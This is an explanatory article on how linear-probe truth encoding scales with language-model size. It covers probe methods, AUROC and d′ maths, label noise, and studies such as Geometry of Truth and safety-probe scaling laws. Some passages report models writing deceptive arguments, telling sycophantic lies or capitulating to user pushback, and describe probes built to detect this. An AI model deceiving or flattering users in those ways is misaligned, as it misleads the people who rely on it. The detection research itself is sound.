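# Plateaus and reversals in how truth encoding scales with language model size

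## What does it mean that larger models encode truth better?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. While it processes a sentence such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", it computes long lists of internal numbers. These numbers often differ in a regular way between true and false sentences, and a simple classifier can then sort the sentences from these numbers alone. Truth encoding is the information in a model's internal numbers that distinguishes true from false statements. Researchers care about it partly because models sometimes output falsehoods that are encoded as false in their internal numbers, and a reliable way to read those numbers would expose them.

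In 2023, the first systematic comparison across model sizes suggested that truth encoding improves as models grow. But "improves" can mean several things, and a model can improve in one sense without improving in another.

### Parameters, tokens, layers and activations

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Developers usually release models in families that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Comparing models within a family is the clearest way to see the effect of size, because models from different developers differ in many other ways.

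Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token is represented by a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each layer computes a result from the vectors and adds it back to them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model based on Meta's LLaMA architecture that has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. Larger models have more layers and longer activations.

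The information in an activation also depends on its token's position, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "Hanoi is in Poland", the activation for "Hanoi" cannot reflect the word "Poland", which comes later. An activation can reflect the whole claim only at the end of the sentence, so studies of truth encoding usually read the activation at the last token or the full stop.

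### Training and testing a linear probe

Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as its input while the language model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. To probe for truth, the experimenter starts with a true/false dataset, a list of statements labelled true or false. The model processes every statement, and the experimenter saves one activation per statement, always from the same layer and the same position in the sentence. The experimenter then typically trains the probe on 80% of these labelled activations and tests it on the other 20%. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) still uses this split, with much the same probes as the 2023 work.

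The most common linear probe is logistic regression. Write x for an activation, w for the weights and b for a constant. The probe's estimate that the statement is true is

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the total error over the labelled statements,

−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ],

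with y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one. The direction in which w points is the probe's truth direction: moving an activation that way raises its score.

A mass-mean probe skips the optimisation. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(x) = σ(θ·x).

The experimenter first subtracts the overall mean from the data, which puts the dividing line at zero. For new statements of the kind the probe was trained on, a corrected version works better: p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

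A made-up example with two coordinates shows how mass-mean and logistic regression probes can find different directions. Suppose two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (2, 3). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the mass-mean direction is their difference, (2, 0), and truth changes only the first coordinate. But another feature, say sentence length, raises both coordinates together, and one true statement ties with one false one along the mass-mean direction. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts out the effect of length and separates all four points. This direction classifies these statements better but is a worse guide to where the truth signal lies, and if length affects the activations of some new kind of statement differently, the subtraction may make classification worse.

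Testing on held-out statements is essential because a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred training statements can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Even a good held-out score needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports that probes extract a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights, and that a probe can succeed by memorising its data. He also stresses that probing is correlational, so a probe may find information that the model does not use to produce its output.

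### Scoring a probe

The obvious way to score a probe is by accuracy, the share of statements it classifies correctly. Many studies prefer AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It orders eight of the nine true–false pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If scores above 0.5 count as true, its accuracy is four out of six. Now suppose a change of wording adds 0.5 to every score. All six statements then score above 0.5 and accuracy falls to one half, which is chance, but AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order is the same. If instead the order reverses completely, AUROC becomes 1/9, or 0.11. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probe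 still separates true from false statements but usually scores the false ones higher.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it can hide differences between good probes. Separation, or d′, has no such limit. It is the distance between the mean scores of true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising d′ from 1 to 3 then lifts AUROC from 0.76 to 0.98, but raising it from 3 to 5 lifts AUROC only to 0.9998, a gain that would look negligible in most results tables. This is a ceiling effect, in which a real improvement doesn't show up because scores are already near their maximum.

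### Linearity, generality and knowledge

The phrase "encodes truth better" can refer to three separate properties. Linearity is how well a linear probe separates true from false held-out statements of the kind it was trained on. Generality, or transfer, is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Knowledge is how many facts the model has stored.

Linear probes often separate true from false statements of one type but fail on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with a "not" inserted. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was about 0, meaning they almost always rated false negated statements as more likely to be true than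 true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both types. Testing only on affirmative statements would have hidden this difference between layers.

Probes still transfer poorly when the data are less tidy. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained conventional correct/incorrect probes (small neural networks rather than linear ones) on a model's own answers to trivia questions. For Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, AUROC was 0.77 on new questions from the same dataset but 0.54 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. They suspect that such probes rely on cues like an answer's length or phrasing, which correlate with correctness in one dataset but not another. When they rearranged the labels so that these cues carried no information, the PopQA score rose to 0.65. The two setups also read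 different tokens, which may explain some of the gain.

A large model also doesn't guarantee a fully general encoding of truth, although *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. A probe trained on another lying dataset gave inverted results, scoring about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The model therefore had a broadly valid truth direction, but a probe trained on a narrow dataset could miss it.

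A model can store a fact, in the sense that it completes "The capital of France is" correctly, without having any direction in its activations that marks true statements as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model memorised the individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, true and false statements also became linearly separable, because telling them apart helps to predict whether the next statement will be true. The toy model is far simpler than a real language model, but it shows that a model can learn facts before it develops a truth encoding.

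Larger models store more facts, so a probe will tend to score better on them simply because fewer of the test statements depend on facts the model lacks. This complicates comparisons across model sizes. To show that truth encoding itself improves, an experiment has to hold knowledge roughly fixed.

### "The Geometry of Truth"

Marks and Tegmark took that approach in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023, revised 2024). Several groups had already trained truth probes, but critics had shown that some failed even on simple statements containing "not", so the probes may have found something that only accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models, released in 2023, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

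They wrote most of the data themselves, using fixed templates and statements that the models were very likely to understand. Each dataset has one topic and one sentence structure, so little varies within it except whether the statements are true, but the datasets differ a good deal from one another.

| Curated dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
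| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "silla" does not mean "neighbor". | true |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| Conjunctions and disjunctions | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | varies |

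Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to rule out some easy shortcuts. For the false city statements, they drew the wrong country in proportion to how often it appears in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed words with several acceptable translations. Each half of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2, so the whole is true half the time. They also added three rougher datasets from earlier work, on companies, common claims and factual recall, which contain some ambiguous statements. Their code and data are public in the repository *geometry of truth*.

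True sentences are usually also probable ones, so a "truth" probe might only be detecting how probable the text is. The correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements it was negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on a separate dataset of non-factual text whose last token was either likely or unlikely. These probes did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probability alone therefore could not explain probes that succeeded on both kinds of dataset.

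The main test was how well probes transferred across datasets. They trained probes on cities alone, on cities with their negations, on "larger than" alone, or on "larger than" and "smaller than" together. They then measured accuracy on every dataset, using the held-out fifth when training and test data were of the same kind. They used logistic regression, mass-mean probes and contrast-consistent search, which works from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. They also trained a probe directly on each test set to get an idea of how accurate a linear probe could be on it.

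Probes generalised better in the larger models. At both 13B and 70B, probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations with all three probing methods. A statement like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" gives no information about what *silla* means, so the probes must have picked up something the two tasks share. Mass-mean probes trailed the other two methods at 7B but caught up in the larger models.

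Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this the wording could explain by training classifiers on letter and word fragments alone, with no language model. On held-out number comparisons, they reached 97–99% accuracy, presumably because a sentence that begins "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. High probe accuracy within those datasets is therefore very weak evidence of truth encoding. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the text-only classifier got 49%, while the published mass-mean probes got 97% at both 13B and 70B. When trained on cities and negated cities and tested on negated translations, it got 50%, while the probes got 96% at 13B and 99% at 70B. So text fragments don't explain these two transfers. Some other published transfer results are much weaker, and accuracy from cities to negated cities fell between 13B and 70B.

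### The hypothesis of growing abstraction

Marks and Tegmark suggested from these results that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth itself. Concepts such as "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China go together, fall in between. In a two-dimensional plot of the number comparisons, the 7B activations clustered by features like the presence of the word "eighty". In the larger models, true and false statements separated, though at 13B the two kinds of comparison separated in opposite directions.

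Simple algebra shows why a half-abstract concept produces good linearity and bad generality. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 when the city and the country are closely associated and −1 when they are not. Suppose a probe's score is a·t + b·s. On affirmative city statements, t and s always agree, so the score is (a + b)·t and the probe looks perfect whatever the mix of a and b. On negated statements, s is the opposite of t, so the score becomes (a − b)·t. If association outweighs truth, the probe gets every answer backwards, which is the pattern Poulis and colleagues saw in early layers. Training on both kinds of statement helps because association then averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones, so it drops out of the mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposites to the training data improved transfer on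 average.

In these terms, the hypothesis is that a grows relative to b as models get larger. It predicts that size should matter little for tests within one dataset and a lot for tests across datasets. On this reading, the result about size goes beyond the fact that larger models know more. Marks and Tegmark point out that nobody would be surprised if a larger model labelled statements more accurately, but better transfer between unrelated topics was not guaranteed. They supported the reading by shifting activations along the probe directions, which changed the models' true/false answers.

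The evidence on size comes from three models in one family, and Marks and Tegmark say that some of their results may not hold elsewhere. The second model is about twice the size of the first, and the third is more than five times the size of the second. Three sizes this far apart are not enough to distinguish steady growth from an early jump followed by a plateau, where the score stops rising over a range of sizes. They are also not enough to establish whether a reversal, a fall in the score at a larger size, is a trend or a quirk of one model. The transfer from numbers to translations is already flat from 13B to 70B, at 97% for both.

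The other limit is the choice of statements. Using only claims that the models very likely understand was a sensible way to keep differences in knowledge out of the comparison, but it also makes the test easy. When a 13B model scores 97%, a 70B model can improve on it by at most three points. Simple, uncontroversial claims also can't be used to separate truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed", a limitation that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Nor can they be used to test how models handle obscure or disputed claims, where a larger model might improve the most.

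## Do the gains stop beyond mid-sized models, or do easy datasets hide them?

Later comparisons cover more model sizes than Marks and Tegmark's three. On simple statements, scores rise steeply among the smallest models and then barely change, which looks like a plateau. On a harder dataset from 2026 that left room for improvement, scores kept rising up to 72B parameters, the largest size compared.

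### An apparent plateau in Llama

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) mainly study how changes in wording affect truth probes, but they also report scores on unaltered statements for four sizes of Meta's Llama. AUROC was 0.59 at 1B, 0.94 at 3B, 0.96 at 8B and 0.98 at 70B. Tripling the size from 1B to 3B added 0.35, while the almost ninefold increase from 8B to 70B added 0.02.

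They don't state which dataset or method produced these four numbers. The dataset is almost certainly True-False, a collection of short statements on six topics such as cities and animals, because they use it in the rest of their size comparison. The method is less clear, because they use three. Two are probes, one linear and one a small neural network, that read the activation at the last token. The third, P(True), shows the model six worked examples and then a statement, asks whether the statement is correct, and uses the probability of the answer "correct" as the score, without reading activations.

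The four numbers probably come from P(True). Haller and colleagues left the 1B model out of their comparison because a score that starts at 0.59 has little room to fall when the wording changes, which makes the model look robust. On True-False, that explanation fits only P(True), whose score fell much more slowly at 1B than at 3B or 8B. The scores of the two activation probes fell at least about as fast at 1B as at 3B and 8B, which would hardly be possible if they had started at 0.59. The jump from 1B to 3B may therefore show that the 3B model is better at answering multiple-choice questions, and the 1B model's activations may separate true from false statements much better than 0.59 suggests. The series also mixes two releases, since the 1B and 3B models are from Llama 3.2 and the other two are from Llama 3.1.

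The curve would be flat at the top whether or not the gains stop beyond mid-sized models. At 8B, all three methods already scored at least 0.96 on True-False, so a larger model could add at most 0.04.

### Converting AUROC to separation

Separation (d′) avoids AUROC's ceiling. To convert between the two, suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with mean m⁺ for true statements and another with mean m⁻ for false ones, both with standard deviation s. Pick one true and one false statement at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference follows a bell curve too. Its mean is m⁺ − m⁻, and its standard deviation is s√2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

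AUROC = Φ((m⁺ − m⁻) / (s√2)) = Φ(d′/√2), and so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

The table applies this to the Llama series. Because the model sizes are unevenly spaced, it also gives the gain per doubling of size, which is the gain from one model to the next divided by the number of doublings (about 1.6 doublings from 1B to 3B, 1.4 from 3B to 8B and 3.1 from 8B to 70B).

| Size | AUROC | Gain per doubling | d′ | Gain per doubling |
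|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.59 | | 0.32 | |
| 3B | 0.94 | 0.221 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| 8B | 0.96 | 0.014 | 2.48 | 0.20 |
| 70B | 0.98 | 0.006 | 2.90 | 0.14 |

The jump below 3B remains after converting AUROC to d′, so AUROC's ceiling did not cause it. The plateau becomes a slow rise. From the second-to-last step to the last, the gain per doubling in model size falls by more than half in AUROC but by less than a third in d′.

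Even this slowdown is uncertain, because the published scores are rounded to two decimals. A score of 0.98 could be between 0.975 and 0.985, and near the ceiling that difference matters a lot. Allowing for rounding, the last gain per doubling could be between 0.07 and 0.21, and the one before it between 0.10 and 0.30. The conversion also assumes bell curves of equal width, which fit poorly when probabilities pile up near 0 and 1. Anyone with the raw scores can avoid this assumption by computing d′ directly, preferably from the scores before σ is applied.

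### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

If some statements carry the wrong label, even a perfect probe cannot reach an AUROC of 1. Suppose that a share ε of the statements labelled true are really false, and the same share of those labelled false are really true. Let A be the AUROC the probe would get with correct labels. Draw one statement from each labelled group:

- With probability (1 − ε)², both labels are right, and the probe orders the pair correctly with probability A.
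- With probability ε², both labels are wrong, and the probe matches the labels with probability 1 − A.
- With probability 2ε(1 − ε), exactly one label is wrong. Both statements are then really true or both really false, so the order is a coin flip.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − ε)²A + ε²(1 − A) + ε(1 − ε) = ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

A perfect probe (A = 1) has an observed score of 1 − ε. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 0.98, which is also the 70B Llama model's score.

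This doesn't mean that 2% of True-False's labels are wrong, but a smaller error rate would also change the shape of the curve. If 1% were wrong, the corrected AUROC would be about 0.949 at 3B, 0.969 at 8B and 0.990 at 70B, which correspond to d′ values of 2.31, 2.65 and 3.28. The last two gains in d′ per doubling of model size would then be 0.24 and 0.20, so a 1% error rate would be enough to hide a nearly steady rise between 3B and 70B.

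The formula assumes that the wrong labels fall at random. In practice they probably cluster on ambiguous statements. A probe on a larger model may be more likely to classify those statements correctly, contradicting the wrong labels, so a better probe could get a lower score.

### Small test sets

The luck of the draw adds more uncertainty. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ true and n₀ false statements, a standard approximation of the squared standard error is

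SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For a score of 0.98 on 300 true and 300 false statements, the standard error is 0.0058, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.011.

Suppose two models score 0.96 and 0.98 on separate test sets of this size. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.010, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Testing both models on the same statements makes the comparison more precise, because a set that happens to be easy for one model will usually be easy for the other.

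Converting to d′ removes the ceiling but not the noise. The interval from 0.969 to 0.991 becomes about 2.6 to 3.3 in d′, which is wider than the whole gain from 8B to 70B in the Llama series. Measuring progress near the ceiling requires thousands of statements, or harder ones.

Small samples can also produce an apparent reversal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how well a linear readout of the activations reveals that a model gives way when a user pushes back, a property related to truth encoding. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the score was flat up to 3B, jumped, then fell from 0.778 at 7B to 0.720 at 14B. But the 14B model gave way so rarely that it supplied only 123 cases, from 61 questions. If the score were a simple accuracy over 123 independent cases, its standard error would be about 0.04, so a fall of 0.058 could easily be chance.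 The paper treats the levelling off as only suggestive because the sample is so small.

### A dataset that leaves room to improve

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tests most directly whether the gains stop. Wu and Wei first tested a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B with existing safety datasets. On some, the probe came close to the maximum score after only 32 training labels. Others had too few labels for the score to level off. In many of the datasets, a classifier given only which words occur in the text could predict the label.

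Wu and Wei therefore built a new truth dataset from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always the true answer for some other subject, so an answer's plausibility on its own reveals little about whether the statement is true. The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses and political parties. For most of these, a subject has only one right answer, which keeps wrong labels rare. They also sampled subjects from all levels of fame so that well-known ones would not dominate.

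The 36,000 test statements involve kinds of fact that do not occur in the probe's training data. A probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and tested on statements about marriages. The score therefore reflects generality as well as linearity, although all the statements are short and affirmative.

Wu and Wei tested the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B with up to a million training labels. Their main probe, which they call CC++, reads all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed token score as the score of the statement. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 at 0.5B to 0.944 at 72B. Wu and Wei describe the trend in terms of the error E = 1 − AUROC, which fell along a power law:

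E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22), with N in billions of parameters.

Under this law, each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. In AUROC, the same law looks like it is levelling off, because that 14% cut adds 0.025 from 0.5B to 1B but only 0.010 from 36B to 72B. In d′, those two gains are about 0.14 and 0.11, so by that measure progress slows a little but doesn't stop.

The largest model gives no hint of a plateau either. The law puts its error at about 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056.

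The error of an ordinary linear probe on the last token also followed a power law, so the result doesn't depend on the unusual probe. With 100,000 labels, the ordinary probe's error fell by about 17% per doubling of model size in the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and by about 19% in the versions that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions also had a lower error at every size.

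Errors also fell in four other model families, all newer than Qwen2.5, by between 7% and 24% per doubling. These families are weaker evidence about large models because Wu and Wei tested no model above 32B in any of them. Two of the families also have only two or three sizes, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Wu and Wei also fitted the law to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next larger one. Across all six of their datasets, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. This supports the overall trend, but it is a weak test for a plateau among the largest models. On truth statements, the law predicts that doubling model size above 30B reduces the error by only about 0.01, so a prediction could be within 0.02 even if the larger model had not improved at all.

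Wrong labels will eventually distort this trend as well. If 3% of the labels were wrong, the observed error could never fall below 0.03, and the line would bend somewhere beyond 72B even if truth encoding kept improving. Anyone who finds such a bend will have to check the labels before calling it a plateau.

### The number of labels changes the shape of the curve

Larger models also need fewer training labels. According to Wu and Wei, the CC++ probe needed about 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model to get halfway from chance to its best score, but only about 240 on the 72B model. They combine the effects of size and labels in one formula, where D is the number of labels:

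E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

The first term is the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of size N. The second is the part of the gap between chance and that error that the probe has yet to close. It shrinks as labels are added, and does so faster for larger models.

The table shows the AUROC this formula gives for three model sizes. The values are approximate, since the formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115.

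| Training labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

For the same models, most of the improvement happens below 7B when the probe is trained on a million labels, and the curve seems to flatten. With 300 labels, most of it happens above 7B, and the curve seems to steepen. Comparing model sizes with a single small training set therefore mixes how much truth information the activations contain with how many examples a probe needs to find it.

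The effect is probably smaller for ordinary linear probes, which have far fewer weights and come close to their best score with fewer labels. It is also smaller on easy datasets, where a few dozen labels can be enough at 7B. But it could matter when a probe is trained on a small model with a few hundred statements, so a very low score at 1B might be partly due to too few examples.

### Better encoding or more knowledge?

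Falling error on Wu and Wei's dataset doesn't prove that truth encoding improves, because part of the gain may come from larger models knowing more of the answers. By including obscure subjects, Wu and Wei made sure that small models would not know many of them.

Marks and Tegmark controlled for what the models knew by using well-known facts, but scores on those facts reached the ceiling. Wu and Wei avoided this ceiling without controlling for the models' knowledge.

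Another of their datasets comes closer to doing both. It turns the truth statements into short conversations in which a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, giving the same reply to the true and false versions. The probe has to detect whether the assistant has agreed with a false claim, so the task still depends on the claim's truth. For this dataset, Wu and Wei kept a fact only if the instruction-trained 0.5B model, the smallest in the family, had accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. Error still fell with size in all five families.

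If the filter worked, extra knowledge cannot explain that fall. But the filter is loose. About 72,000 of 576,000 pairs (12%) passed, and random guessing would pass 25%, so the 0.5B model may have passed many of the surviving pairs by chance. A stricter filter could test each fact in several wordings and keep only those the smallest model gets right every time.

The evidence so far rules out a general plateau in probe scores between 7B and 72B, at least for Qwen2.5 on hard factual statements. It doesn't show how much of the continued rise is due to truth encoding itself.

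### Other comparisons across sizes

Other studies support the jump among small models but are less informative about larger ones. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that every type of falsehood probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on four sizes of Qwen2.5. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B model, below 70% for 3B, and about 80% for both 7B and 14B. Since 80% is well below the maximum, a ceiling effect cannot explain why accuracy stopped rising at 7B. Qwen2.5 therefore seems a better candidate for a real plateau than the Llama series.

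However, the experiment measures something more complicated than the truth of a statement. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The probe was then used to classify whether an argument defended a wrong answer, based on its last token. Small models were worse at writing such arguments. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but the probes for different model sizes were still applied to different texts. The chance result at 1.5B may partly reflect muddled arguments, and the similar results at 7B and 14B could be due to changes in the texts and in the encoding that offset each other.

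Extra training made a larger difference than doubling the size from 7B to 14B. Boxo and colleagues also tested a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further to reason step by step. Its probe exceeded 90%, about ten points higher than the probes for the ordinary 7B and 14B models. They didn't test any models larger than 14B.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different readout, called TruthV. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of fixed vectors, and for every token the layer adds them up with different weights. Some of these weights tend to be highest when an answer is correct. TruthV uses 30 labelled examples to pick the most reliable 0.1% of the vectors. For a new multiple-choice question, each selected vector counts as a vote for the answer that gives it the highest weight. The method uses no classifier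 and only has to compare answers to the same question.

The average accuracy over ten datasets rose in each of the three pairs of models that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.3% | Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0% | Llama-2-13B | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% |

These averages are far from 100%, so they had room to rise. But the effect of size varied a lot between datasets, even within one pair of models. Between Llama-2-7B and 13B, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. It barely changed on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions (70.1% to 70.4%), and fell from 75.4% to 73.5% on SWAG, another completion test. The comparison stops at 13B, below the sizes at which the Llama scores flatten most.

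*DRIFT* (2026) tests models of up to 32B parameters, but its detector measures answer correctness, using a model's activations to predict whether the answer the model has just given is right. Across Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B, the detector's AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, but rose on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The flat result on WebQuestions is hard to interpret because each model makes different mistakes for the detector to find. A larger model answers more of the easy questions correctly, so its remaining mistakes are on harder questions and may be harder to detect. The detector could improve and still get the same score. A truth probe tested on a fixed list of statements doesn't have this problem.

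*DRIFT* also reports a second measure, AURAC, which rose on both datasets, gaining 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro between 7B and 32B. To compute it, the experimenter removes the answers the detector rates least reliable, step by step, and averages the model's accuracy on the answers left at each step. This average depends on how often the model is right, so AURAC can rise with size even if the detector gets no better, which makes it weak evidence about a plateau in truth encoding.

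### Shifting activations at 13B and 70B

Experiments that change a model's activations give a second way to compare sizes when accuracy is near its ceiling. Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B with two Spanish–English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third translation, they added a probe's truth direction to its activations or subtracted it.

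They set the length of the shift so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured how much the shift changed the difference between the model's probabilities for TRUE and FALSE. An effect of 0 means the difference did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

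The table gives the effects for eight combinations of training data and probe. The first number in each cell is the effect of shifting false statements towards true, and the second is the effect of shifting true statements towards false.

| Training data | Probe | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
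| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

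The effects rise steeply with model size for logistic regression probes, whatever the training data, but hardly change for mass-mean probes trained on cities and negations. Yet Marks and Tegmark report that the different kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

The two-coordinate example from the introduction to probes suggests how this could happen. In that example, logistic regression tilted its direction from (2, 0) to (1, −1) to cancel out sentence length. A shift along (1, −1) that flips the probe's classification moves the first coordinate, which carries truth, by 1 instead of 2, and also changes the second. The probe classifies perfectly, but its direction works poorly for steering the model.

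If this is what happens at 13B, the rise at 70B would mean that other features interfere less with truth in the larger model, so logistic regression has to tilt its direction less. That would be a real change in the activations that classification accuracy did not reveal. It would not mean that the truth signal became stronger, and the best mass-mean directions show no such increase.

The last row shows the clearest sign of a hidden gain. The accuracy of these mass-mean probes on translations stayed flat from 13B to 70B, but the effect of shifting activations along their direction rose from 0.26 to 0.66 for false statements and from 0.53 to 1.03 for true ones. The direction learned from numbers had much more influence on how the 70B model labelled translations than on how the 13B model did.

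These effects are limited evidence, partly because Marks and Tegmark report them for only two model sizes. A direction can also have a large effect without tracking truth. For example, their mass-mean probe for text probability was a poor truth classifier overall, but shifting along its direction still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 at 13B. Truth and probability nearly coincide among the translations, so a shift towards "probable" can look like a shift towards "true".

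The effects at 70B may also underestimate how much influence the model's truth directions have, because of where the activations were changed. Marks and Tegmark changed them at the end of each statement, where information about the whole claim collects in the two smaller models. In the 70B model, they saw this for city statements but not for translations, so changes at that position may miss part of the information the model uses.

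## Why do model families of similar size differ?

Two models with about the same number of parameters can differ more in truth encoding than a mid-sized and a large model from the same family. In the clearest example, from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the negated versions. Both sets depend on the same facts, so missing knowledge wouldn't explain why a probe worked on the first set but not the second.

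They repeated this for six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish translations and general scientific facts. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean, a linear support vector machine (which separates the two groups by the widest gap) and a small neural network. They counted a transfer as successful if its AUROC was above chance (0.5).

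| Model | Successful topics, base model | Successful topics, chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 6 | not reported |
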